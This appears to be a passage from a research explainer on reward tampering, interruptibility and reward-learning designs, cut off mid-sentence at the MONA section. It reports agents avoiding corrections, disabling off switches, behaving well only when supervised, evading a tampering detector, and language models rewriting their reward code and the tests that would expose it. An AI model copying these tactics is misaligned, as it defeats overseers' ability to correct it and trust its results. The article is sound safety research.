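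They illustrate the problem with a two-state environment. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay there, or earn 1 and move to the second state, where it can earn another 1 but an interruption would reduce that to 0. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, taking the 1s is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying put is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, taking the 1s is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays forever in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, while a safely interruptible agent still values taking the 1s at 2 and keeps entering the second state.

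Orseau and Armstrong also applied the idea to an ideal agent, to answer the worry that a superintelligent system would inevitably resist shutdown. They adapted an agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011, rather than AIXI, which may explore too little to find the best policy. They proved that the adapted agent can be safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment. The guarantee concerns the agent's long-run average performance, so it does not rule out resistance early on.

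Everitt and his co-authors applied the same idea to changes in the reward function. At each step, a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would control all its future actions and never see its future settings. Its diagram has only one decision-maker, and no path leads from Θ₂ to the reward it is maximising, so the agent has no motive to protect or change its reward function. The calculation is also simpler, because the agent does not have to work backwards or predict its later settings.

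Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the reward function was correct and wanted to stop human interventions from distorting what the agent learned. In the reward-tampering paper, the function may be wrong, and the same indifference lets the user fix it.

### Three assumptions

The conclusions about both agents depend on arrows that are missing from the diagrams. Everitt and his co-authors state each missing arrow as an assumption:

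| Assumption | Meaning | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | The agent changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate |
| Uninformative | Once the state and action are known, the settings do not help to predict the next state | The agent changes its function because the user's reaction will reveal something useful |
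| State-based | The score for a future step depends on the state then, not on the settings then | The agent keeps the user away because its function penalises changes to itself |

The first two failures are the paper's own examples. Privacy could fail if other people or programs can read the agent's reward function and use it to decide whether to trust the agent. The agent might then adopt a more agreeable function to improve its reputation. The second failure affects only TI-considering agents, because a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would never see its later settings and so does not expect to learn anything from them.

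An invented example shows how the third assumption can fail. Suppose designers try to deter tampering by deducting 5 points for every step on which the settings differ from today's. The penalty would also apply when the user corrects the settings. Even a TI-ignoring agent would then have a motive to tamper by avoiding the user, because there is again an arrow from future settings to its reward.

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues had used a single condition for all of this, modification independence, and described part of it as "mainly a technical assumption". By 2021, Everitt and his co-authors thought the three assumptions pointed to real failures and would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling. They also accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy the assumptions. In those settings, designers can use the assumptions to decide what to check, but not as a guarantee of safety.

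### Rocks and diamonds with numbers

DeepMind added the rocks-and-diamonds grid, which contains one diamond and two rocks, to *AI Safety Gridworlds* on 13 August 2019. Each environment in that collection has a performance score that the agent never sees, which plays a role similar to the intended reward here. The reward function starts at +1 per rock and −1 per diamond, the reverse of what the user wants.

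The arithmetic below is an illustration and does not come from the paper. It counts ten steps with the objects already in place and ignores the time needed to move them. The agent chooses between three plans, and each design values them differently:

| Plan | Standard | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect rocks and avoid the user | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Visit the user first | 10 | −10 | 20 |
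| Flip the diamond tile first | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The standard agent scores each plan with the reward settings that plan would produce. Flipping the diamond tile makes each of the three objects worth +1, which gives 30 points over ten steps, so the agent tampers.

The TI-considering agent scores everything with the original settings but predicts its later behaviour correctly. If it visits the user, it will then collect the diamond, which is worth −1 per step under the original settings. If it flips the tile, it will collect everything, which is worth 2 − 1 = 1 per step. Both are worse than collecting the two rocks, so it avoids the user and leaves the tiles alone.

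The TI-ignoring agent expects to collect rocks whatever happens to its settings, so it values all three plans at 20. Convenience then decides between them. In the paper's version of the grid, the agent meets the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. The results are:

| Agent | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One diamond, two rocks | 30 | −10 |
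| TI-considering | Two rocks | 20 | −20 |
| TI-ignoring, after meeting the user | One diamond | 10 | 10 |
| TI-ignoring, without meeting the user | Two rocks | 20 | −20 |

The TI-considering agent never touches a settings tile, but it does worse for the user than the agent that tampers, which does collect the diamond. By the paper's definition, the TI-considering agent also tampers, because walking around the user breaks one of the conditions the designers rely on. Judging the future by the current reward function therefore removes the motive to install an easier reward function, but it removes the motive to block a correction only if the agent also ignores time-inconsistency.

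The outcome also depends on whether the initial reward function was correct. In the version of the grid in Everitt and colleagues' plain-language account, the function initially rewards diamonds, and the agent can change the rule by pushing a word, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. A TI-considering agent would do well there because it would protect a correct function.

The last row of the table shows the weakness of indifference. A TI-ignoring agent does not look for the user, so the user has to be on its route or come to it. It also does not avoid the settings tiles, so it would step on one that lay on the shortest path to a rock. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent in their experiment could likewise start collecting rocks if it pushed the word by accident.

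### Which design to choose

Everitt and his co-authors say the choice depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or for the user to be able to change that function. This favours the TI-ignoring agent if the designers expect to find mistakes in the function.

Everitt and Hutter noted in 2018 that a TI-ignoring agent would not resist being converted into a TI-considering one, but a TI-considering agent would resist being converted back because it foresees changes to itself. Designers who are unsure which to use can therefore keep both options by starting with a TI-ignoring agent, while starting with a TI-considering one may commit them to it.

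But even a TI-ignoring agent is not fully correctable. Everitt and Hutter point out that it might build helper agents to pursue its goals. If it built a second robot to push rocks and the user then corrected the first, the second would keep pushing rocks. In the theory, the helper is part of the state of the world, so correcting the main agent's settings does not change the helper. A TI-ignoring agent also has little reason to improve its own software, since it does not consider that better software would help it later.

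Ignoring future changes is also wasteful when they are known in advance. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night. It should accept the interruption and also leave its work in good order beforehand, which an agent that expects no interruption will not do. They thought this might need a completely different solution. Similarly, a TI-ignoring agent that knew its user would start rewarding diamonds tomorrow would still spend today filling the goal area with rocks.

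### Old designs under new names

Most of these designs appeared under other names in earlier papers:

| What the agent does | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the future with the function or reward it will have then | Hedonistic | Reward-signal optimiser | Standard RL agent |
| Scores the future with its present function | Uses its current utility function | Simulation optimiser | Current-RF agent |
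| Foresees how changes to itself will affect its later actions | Realistic | Self-corruption aware | TI-considering |
| Plans as if its present policy or function will guide its later actions | Ignorant | Self-corruption unaware | TI-ignoring |

The match is close but not exact. The realistic and ignorant agents of 2016 both used their present utility function by definition, while an agent in the 2018 report could foresee changes to itself and still maximise its reward signal. The match is loosest in the first row, because an agent that maximises its reward signal can also interfere with the signal directly, without changing the function.

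The 2019 paper moved the reward function into the environment, where both the user and the agent can change it. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues could only predict that an agent would resist correction, but this resistance now follows from a path in the diagram. The paper also replaced modification independence with three assumptions that designers can check separately, and showed that a TI-ignoring agent needs only two of them.

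It also turned an agent's ignorance, which had looked like a defect in 2016, into a useful design. Earlier theory had not always distinguished ignorance from foresight. Everitt and colleagues observed, for example, that Hibbard's proposition that an agent will not modify itself also holds for ignorant agents.

The later results are weaker in one respect. The 2016 theorem guarantees how well a realistic agent performs, whereas the later paper uses diagrams to argue which instrumental goals an agent can have. The soundness theorem for influence diagrams covers only a single decision, but the TI-considering agent has a separate decision-maker at every step. The claim that this agent will only preserve its reward function therefore rests on the paper's informal argument.

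Several groups share credit for these designs. The ideas of scoring the future with the present reward function and having an agent foresee changes to itself both came from universal AI, and the ANU group had formalised them before Everitt joined DeepMind. The case for the TI-ignoring design, in which the agent deliberately ignores such changes, owes more to DeepMind, where Orseau worked by 2016. DeepMind's contribution came through a collaboration with Armstrong, who was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and also affiliated with MIRI. In 2015, he had already proposed giving agents compensatory rewards so that an interruption would not bias them.

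## What if the goal is still being learned, or the evidence for it can be faked?

A TI-ignoring agent accepts a correction when it comes but does not plan for one. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that knows people disapprove of stealing, although its reward function does not yet penalise it. The agent steals until somebody notices and corrects the function. An agent that took future feedback into account might never start stealing, but it could also plan to manipulate the feedback. In the reward-tampering paper, they therefore look for designs in which the agent can learn its goal but cannot choose it. They also cover input tampering, in which the agent leaves the reward function alone and falsifies the information the function receives.

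### When learning a goal becomes choosing one

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define what it means for an agent to have no choice over its goal. Armstrong's three co-authors were all at DeepMind. In their example, a child who may become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 points against 1 for medicine. Whether the child learns the goal or chooses it depends on what the parents would say:

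| What the child expects | Can the child steer the result? | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career | No | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Not on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes | Riggable |

Let h be a complete record of actions and observations, μ a possible environment, π a policy and R a reward function. The definitions are then:

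- uninfluenceable: P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over environments μ
- unriggable: Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h], summed over records h, is the same for every policy π

In an uninfluenceable process, the environment fixes the probability of each reward function, and the agent's experience only helps it work out which environment it is in. If the parents always agree, asking either one only tells the child which environment it is in. Unriggability is a weaker condition, requiring only that no policy can shift the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with. If the parents answer independently, and each is equally likely to choose banking or the alternative, the child has a 50% chance of being told to go into banking whichever parent it asks. That process is unriggable but still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the right career depends on whom the child asks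 and not on a fact about the world.

A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a certain loss. Armstrong and colleagues add a 1-point penalty for asking the mother, whichever career follows. A child who knows she will say banker still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor on the father's advice. Yet asking her is worse by either standard, since becoming a banker then scores 9 instead of 10 by the banker's standard, and becoming a doctor scores 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind. They also prove that for every riggable process, there is some way of reassigning the reward functions that makes the best policy accept such a loss.

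An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process in some ways. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function normally rewards it when its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the opponent's reward function instead. The process is unriggable because each reward function still has a probability of one half after the swap. But the agent has a reason to make the swap, and does, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

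Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable process with a larger set of possible environments. So even an uninfluenceable process can make the agent lose on purpose, although its possible environments would have to include odd ones in which the coin's result depends on whether the agent made the swap.

Everitt and colleagues adopt the word "uninfluenceable" but explain it by the weaker condition, that the expected result is the same whatever the agent does. This makes little difference to their two designs, because Armstrong and colleagues count both as uninfluenceable in the stricter sense. Armstrong and colleagues treat the user's wishes as part of the unknown environment, so their definitions apply to almost any way of learning a goal. By contrast, the influence diagrams have a separate node for the intended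 settings, Θ*, so one can trace how an agent might interfere.

### Treating the goal as a hidden fact

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward, R(Sₜ; Θ*), without seeing Θ*. The user provides data Dₜ, such as instructions or demonstrations, which the agent uses as evidence about Θ*. CIRL, in which an agent infers a person's goal from their actions, works this way.

The diagram has arrows from Θ* to the rewards and to the data, and information links from the data to the agent's later actions. The data can therefore affect the reward only through the agent's decisions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent's only possible reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about Θ*. This conclusion depends on versions of the three assumptions behind the current-reward-function designs: the data do not affect the world directly, they reveal nothing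 about how the world works, and the rewards do not depend on them.

Forging the data does not help, because an agent that reasons correctly learns nothing from evidence it has made up. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user wants diamonds and a 40 per cent chance that the user wants rocks. If it forges a message asking for rocks, these probabilities do not change, because the forged message would be the same whichever the user wanted. If genuine messages are right nine times out of ten, a genuine request for rocks would raise the probability of rocks to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 86 per cent.

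In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, while a TI-ignoring agent meets the user only if they are on its way. A direct learner also has reason to keep the user able to send data and to avoid steps that would be hard to reverse if it were wrong about the goal.

These benefits depend on the likelihood, P(Dₜ₊₁ | Θ*, Sₜ, Aₜ), which gives the probability of each piece of data for each possible goal. The designers have to supply the likelihood, because the agent never observes Θ* or the rewards that follow from it and so cannot learn the likelihood from experience. For CIRL, they can derive it by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally, but data the agent has tampered with may not look like rational behaviour. In an early version of the paper, the grid contains an expert and a fool. An agent whose likelihood gives both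 the same credibility may ask both and average their answers.

A wrong likelihood can also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Ignoring the correction would be right if the user had made a mistake, but the agent uses the same wrong likelihood to judge whether the user did.

In 2018, Everitt and Hutter had considered a different safeguard for systems in which a separate component learns the reward. It would restrict the agent to policies under which the component's expected future belief equals its present one. They worried that there might be no such policy if the agent could predict exactly what the component would learn.

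An agent's incentive to get better information is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it might lead the agent to interrogate the user forcefully. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious danger. It studies an assistant that shares a person's goals but has to learn what they are. If the person chooses whatever is immediately best for her, the assistant's best response may be to hide information from her so that her choice reveals her preferences. For example, a shopper who knows that the red bicycle has a bad brake will take the blue one, whichever colour she likes. If she doesn't know about the brake, her choice shows which colour she prefers. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences directly.

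### Asking what the feedback would have been

The other uninfluenceable design bases the goal on the feedback the agent would have received if it had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope holding a note that specifies the agent's reward function. If the agent must maximise the reward function somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence its goal. If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. If it must maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note is useless, because its note would not be evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

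The designers choose a fixed policy, π_safe, and the agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed π_safe. One suggestion is to train π_safe in an isolated simulation until it is reasonably competent but still below human level.

Everitt and colleagues draw this design as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of most nodes. One copy shows what happens under the agent's real policy, and the other shows what would have happened under π_safe. To compare policies, the agent:

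1. predicts the states and reward functions that would follow from a policy
2. uses them as evidence about the intended settings, Θ*
3. works out the settings Θ′ₜ that the user would have produced under π_safe
4. scores the real states with these hypothetical settings, Σ R(Sₜ; Θ′ₜ)

The agent's actions have a path to the real states but not to the hypothetical settings Θ′ₜ. The agent can therefore get more reward by doing the task, but not by changing how the user would have responded to π_safe. The real settings matter only as information about the hypothetical ones. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, π_safe might walk to the user and stay there. An agent that already knows how the user changes the reward function can predict that, under π_safe, the function would have come to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

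Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid based on the career example. The agent starts between its parents, with money to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square away, the mother is two, and every turn costs 0.1. The safe policy goes to the mother, so the counterfactual agent takes her answer as the correct one. They trained agents 1,000 times in each situation, and calculated these values for the best policies:

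| What the agents expect | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, on either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first situation, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because its goal does not change until it hears her. In the second, it avoids asking because it can count half the banker's reward as long as it stays officially undecided. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

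The scoring favours the counterfactual agent because the experimenters made the mother's answer correct when they chose π_safe. If the safe policy had led to the father, his answer would have been correct. Choosing π_safe therefore partly means deciding what the goal should be.

Designers of a counterfactual agent do not need to specify what tampered data would look like. If the user's way of giving feedback works the same in reality and under π_safe, the agent can learn it from experience. But the agent may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under π_safe. Suppose the agent finds a new way of moving rocks that breaks a fence, and the user changes the reward function to forbid it. Under π_safe, the agent would not have found this method and the user would not have forbidden it, so the correction may not count. This is a serious weakness, because designers especially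 need to be able to correct behaviour they did not foresee. Both uninfluenceable designs can also require a lot of computation.

Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses uninfluenceable learning but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. The agent has no incentive to prevent this, and afterwards behaves like an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

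### A model of faked inputs

The designs so far assume that the reward function receives the true state of the world. A real reward function receives observations, perhaps from a camera, which the agent may be able to falsify. To model this, Everitt and colleagues add a variable for the relation between the task-relevant features of the world and the observation. If we call it Φₜ, then

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Φₜ)

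The agent tampers with the input if it moves Φₜ outside the range the designers intended. The diagram shows the motive as a path, A₁ → Φ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to its view, which moves with the agent like a sticker on a lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles in its view with fake diamonds and going to the goal area.

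In principle, the agent could score future states with the current Φ, just as a current-reward-function agent uses its current reward function. But it would have to calculate what the camera would show in any imagined state, and the relation between the world and the camera image is too complex for designers to write down.

An agent has less reason to fake its observations if its reward function relies on the same ones, because faking them also deprives the agent of information it needs in order to act. Separate sensors for the agent and the reward function would remove this restraint.

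### Rewards based on history or beliefs

A reward function can take as input the complete history of actions and observations, which shows what the agent has done. If some fixed policy reliably completes the task, the function can give reward only as long as the agent follows that policy, so faking observations brings no reward. In the grid, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and stops. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but designers who knew the right policy would normally just program it. A useful function would have to reward success without prescribing the steps, which is difficult when the agent can influence the evidence. It would also not protect against an agent that replaces the function itself.

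The more practical proposal is Hibbard's from 2012. His agent first learns a model q of its environment, and then computes utility from the hidden states of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history and z is a possible sequence of hidden states. The agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate because it needs them to estimate z.

In one of his examples, the agent earns 1 point for correctly predicting the next position of a switch. The switch takes a random position every fourth step and stays put in between. An agent that watches the switch predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. An agent rewarded for matching its raw observation could instead choose what it observes and score 1 every time.

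Hibbard supports the approach with two examples but does not prove that it works for agents in general. He notes that it depends on the environment being partly unpredictable. If the switch followed a fixed pattern, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to watch the switch. The designers also have to describe what they value before the agent has learned its model. For instance, they might specify that John Smith should be healthy, but the agent cannot pursue this unless something in its model matches the description.

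Everitt and colleagues turn this into a belief-based reward, R(Bₜ; Θ), where Bₜ is the agent's summary of what it has learned from its history. The reward function then depends on how the agent represents its beliefs. One predictive model might encode 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a later one encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old format would reward the opposite behaviour.

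A TI-considering agent may try to preserve its predictive model as well as its reward function, while a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence either. Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs accurately. Otherwise, the agent may earn reward by entering belief states that the function misreads. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it is making progress, since its beliefs cannot contain information that its history lacks.

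An early version of the paper also considers whether an agent might deceive its future self into expecting more reward. Everitt and colleagues argue that the agent would gain nothing from this, because it chooses actions based on its present beliefs about what will happen. But in practice, the component that searches for a good policy often exploits errors in the learned model. They say this component can have bad incentives even if the whole system does not, but they expect the usual result to be an ineffective agent.

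### Two strategies, and the reward that someone still has to specify

Apart from history-based rewards, all the paper's designs use at least one of two strategies to block the route from the agent's actions to tampering. One is to judge future situations by the current version of something that might change:

- the reward function, in current-reward-function agents
- the predictive model, in agents with belief-based rewards
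- the learning process, in direct learning and counterfactual designs

The other strategy is to make the reward depend on a hidden variable that the agent cannot influence, such as Θ* or the feedback that would have been given if the agent had followed π_safe. Using current versions leads to time-inconsistency, while hidden variables are harder to specify and take more computation. Designers can combine the strategies, for example by giving a TI-ignoring agent belief-based rewards.

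Everitt and colleagues list several limits of their work. They assume that time passes in separate steps, that the agent has well-defined channels for acting and observing, and that the intended task never changes. They don't consider side effects or the motives that might come from objectives other than reward, such as curiosity, and they leave turning their principles into practical algorithms to later work.

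Most importantly, the designs provide no method for specifying a good reward function. A TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards would still drive the *Coast Runners* boat in circles, because the designers rewarded the wrong thing.

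## Have these designs been tested, and do they apply to today's language models?

Researchers have tested several of these ideas in small simulated worlds, where agents mostly behaved as predicted. Language models also interfere with their own tests and scoring code. But the current-reward-function design does not transfer to them directly, because their usual training has no step where the model scores predicted futures. A related idea, short-sighted training guided by approval, has transferred better, and Google DeepMind tried it on language models in 2025.

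### The first gridworld tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* trained two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps in each environment. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, is "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. A2C is "on-policy", meaning it learns only from what its current policy does.

In four environments, both algorithms earned a high observed reward but did badly on the hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In the tomato garden, the agents put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered. In another grid, the shortest route crossed a tile that carried a 30-point penalty only when a supervisor was present, and both agents took that route whenever the supervisor was away.

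A2C and Rainbow behaved differently in a grid with an off switch. One tile on the way to the goal stopped the agent half the time, but a detour led past a button that disabled the interruption. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. The experimenters first had to adjust Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action it carried out instead of the one it had proposed.

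These tests were deliberately unfair because they judged agents by a score the agents never saw and so could not aim for. They confirmed that ordinary algorithms have no built-in protection against faulty rewards, but did not test a remedy.

### Which algorithms ignore interference

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) disproved the explanation suggested by the 2017 results, that off-policy algorithms ignore interference and on-policy ones adapt to it. In the paper's model, the agent's policy proposes an action, but a separate rule determines which action the agent carries out. The rule can represent a supervisor's override, a damaged motor or a safety constraint.

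The algorithms they compared include three that keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target. If R is the reward just received, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor, the targets are:

- Q-learning: R + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′
- virtual Sarsa: R + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy
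- empirical Sarsa: R + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually carries out next

The targets for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa never include the action that a supervisor imposes. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms approach the policy that would be best without interference, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, so the earlier explanation fails. Empirical Sarsa takes into account interference with its later actions but not with its current one. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries whole policies and favours those that receive the most reward, so it adapts to every kind of interference.

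They tested all four in a task with a flawed reward function. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and a tenth of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. Before any real work, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3 points. The last column below is calculated from these payoffs:

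| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality would average a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their failures reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

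Agents that ignore interference can also fail to avoid it when it is harmful. In another grid, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers face the same tradeoff when choosing between TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents.

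### A world without a secure reward channel

In these tests, the reward still reached the agent through a channel it could not tamper with. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed that channel. REALab is a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks represents its reward. The agent learns only from the number it reads off the blocks, which it can push or carry. Moving one block falsifies the reward for a single step, and moving the other falsifies it from then on.

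The experimenters measure tampering as the difference between the number the system wrote and the number the agent read. This measure does not distinguish deliberate tampering from an accidental bump, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested a two-part remedy in REALab. First, a supervisor scores how good an action is for the long run, and the agent maximises only the score of its next action, so it has no reason to prepare for later tampering. Second, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. This second part applies the decoupled feedback of 2017 to actions instead of states.

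Suppose the agent can work, which has an approval of 1, or push a block, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads. An ordinary agent reads 1 for working and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. Now suppose a decoupled agent takes each action half the time. Pushing adds 5 on average to the score for whichever action it asks about, so it reads an average of 6 for working and 5 for pushing, and working still looks better by 1.

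Like the theorems, the example assumes that tampering shifts the feedback by the same amount whichever action the agent asked about. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update for their policy-gradient version is then the same as without tampering. The guarantee fails if the agent can persuade the supervisor to approve of tampering specifically.

They counted an episode as tampering if the difference between the two numbers ever exceeded 10. In the main task, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a door was worth 10. "Decoupled" in the table means that the agent asked about a separately drawn action:

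| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate is a baseline for accidents. The best decoupled agent matched that rate. Most of the improvement came from short-sighted approval, and decoupling then removed more than half of the remaining tampering. The detector had worked well on earlier agents, but the agent that trained against it learned to tamper without triggering it, and did so in 46 per cent of episodes.

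The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task with secure rewards. The experiment therefore supports using the method when the supervisor already knows which actions are good, but it does not show how well the method works with less informed human supervisors.

### A deep-learning agent that keeps its current values

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, argue that earlier work on agents that judge changes by their current utility included no practical evaluation. At the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, they built a version for standard deep-learning algorithms. The agent first learns a reward model and value estimates from data without hacking. When it later receives a reward that its model did not predict, the program:

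1. makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it
2. predicts how each copy would act, and scores both with the agent's current reward model and value estimates
3. keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well

In their version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch raises the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10. An ordinary agent learns to use the switch. The new agent predicts that learning from the +10 would make it collect rocks. Its current model gives that behavior a low score, so the agent discards the experience.

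The method performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the intended reward in all seven tasks, which comprised four grids and three simulated robots. But much of the protection came from the clean starting data. In the grid where the researchers varied the amount of these data, the method did no better than an ordinary algorithm when it had none. Freezing the reward model after the first stage worked as well as the method in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where the frozen model contained errors.

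In the tomato garden, where the danger is input tampering, the method worked only because the researchers gave it a model of the world that the bucket could not distort. The method also does not correct any flaw that the agent has already learned to value, such as the boat's extra reward for hitting blocks.

This agent resembles the TI-considering design, so it might also reject a genuine correction. Opryshko and colleagues did not test this, but they warn that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences.

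### Language models that alter their tests

*Sycophancy to subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic paper, trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, beginning with flattery. It then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, although the training had never included editing that code. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that could have exposed the edit. A model that had not been trained on the series never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

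In 2025, METR measured how often OpenAI's o3, a commercial model, cheated on tasks that METR had not designed to provoke cheating. It cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent) on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on a broader set of mostly software tasks. Rates therefore depend heavily on the task, and METR suggested that models cheated more on the research tasks partly because they could see the scoring function.

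Newer models still cheat even when they cannot succeed by editing the tests directly. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on coding tasks with tests that no valid solution could pass. The model still passed in 30 runs, and a second AI model confirmed 20 of them as reward hacks.

Whether an agent has cheated depends partly on its instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted it. The agents were told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted once all tests passed, so an agent that changed its code to fit the faulty test arguably followed part of its instructions. The researchers also ran a version that explicitly gave the specification priority. In either version, fitting code to the faulty test counts as gaming the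 test rather than tampering with it.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the 2017 gridworlds into text. They first tested four existing models without further training. In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.3 but a hidden score of 3.4. The prompts did not describe the objective or the reward, so such gaps are weak evidence that a model was seeking reward. In another case, a Qwen model appeared safe only by accident, because it walked into the interruption tile after mistaking it for an object to collect.

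Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are more informative. Before training, small Qwen models scored near the bottom on both measures. After reinforcement learning in the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22, but their hidden score ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. They stepped back and forth on one arrow tile instead of completing laps. In some environments, the researchers also tried more detailed feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory, but none of these solved the problem.

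### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a remedy on language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two training objectives for an action aᵢ in state sᵢ are:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected later rewards
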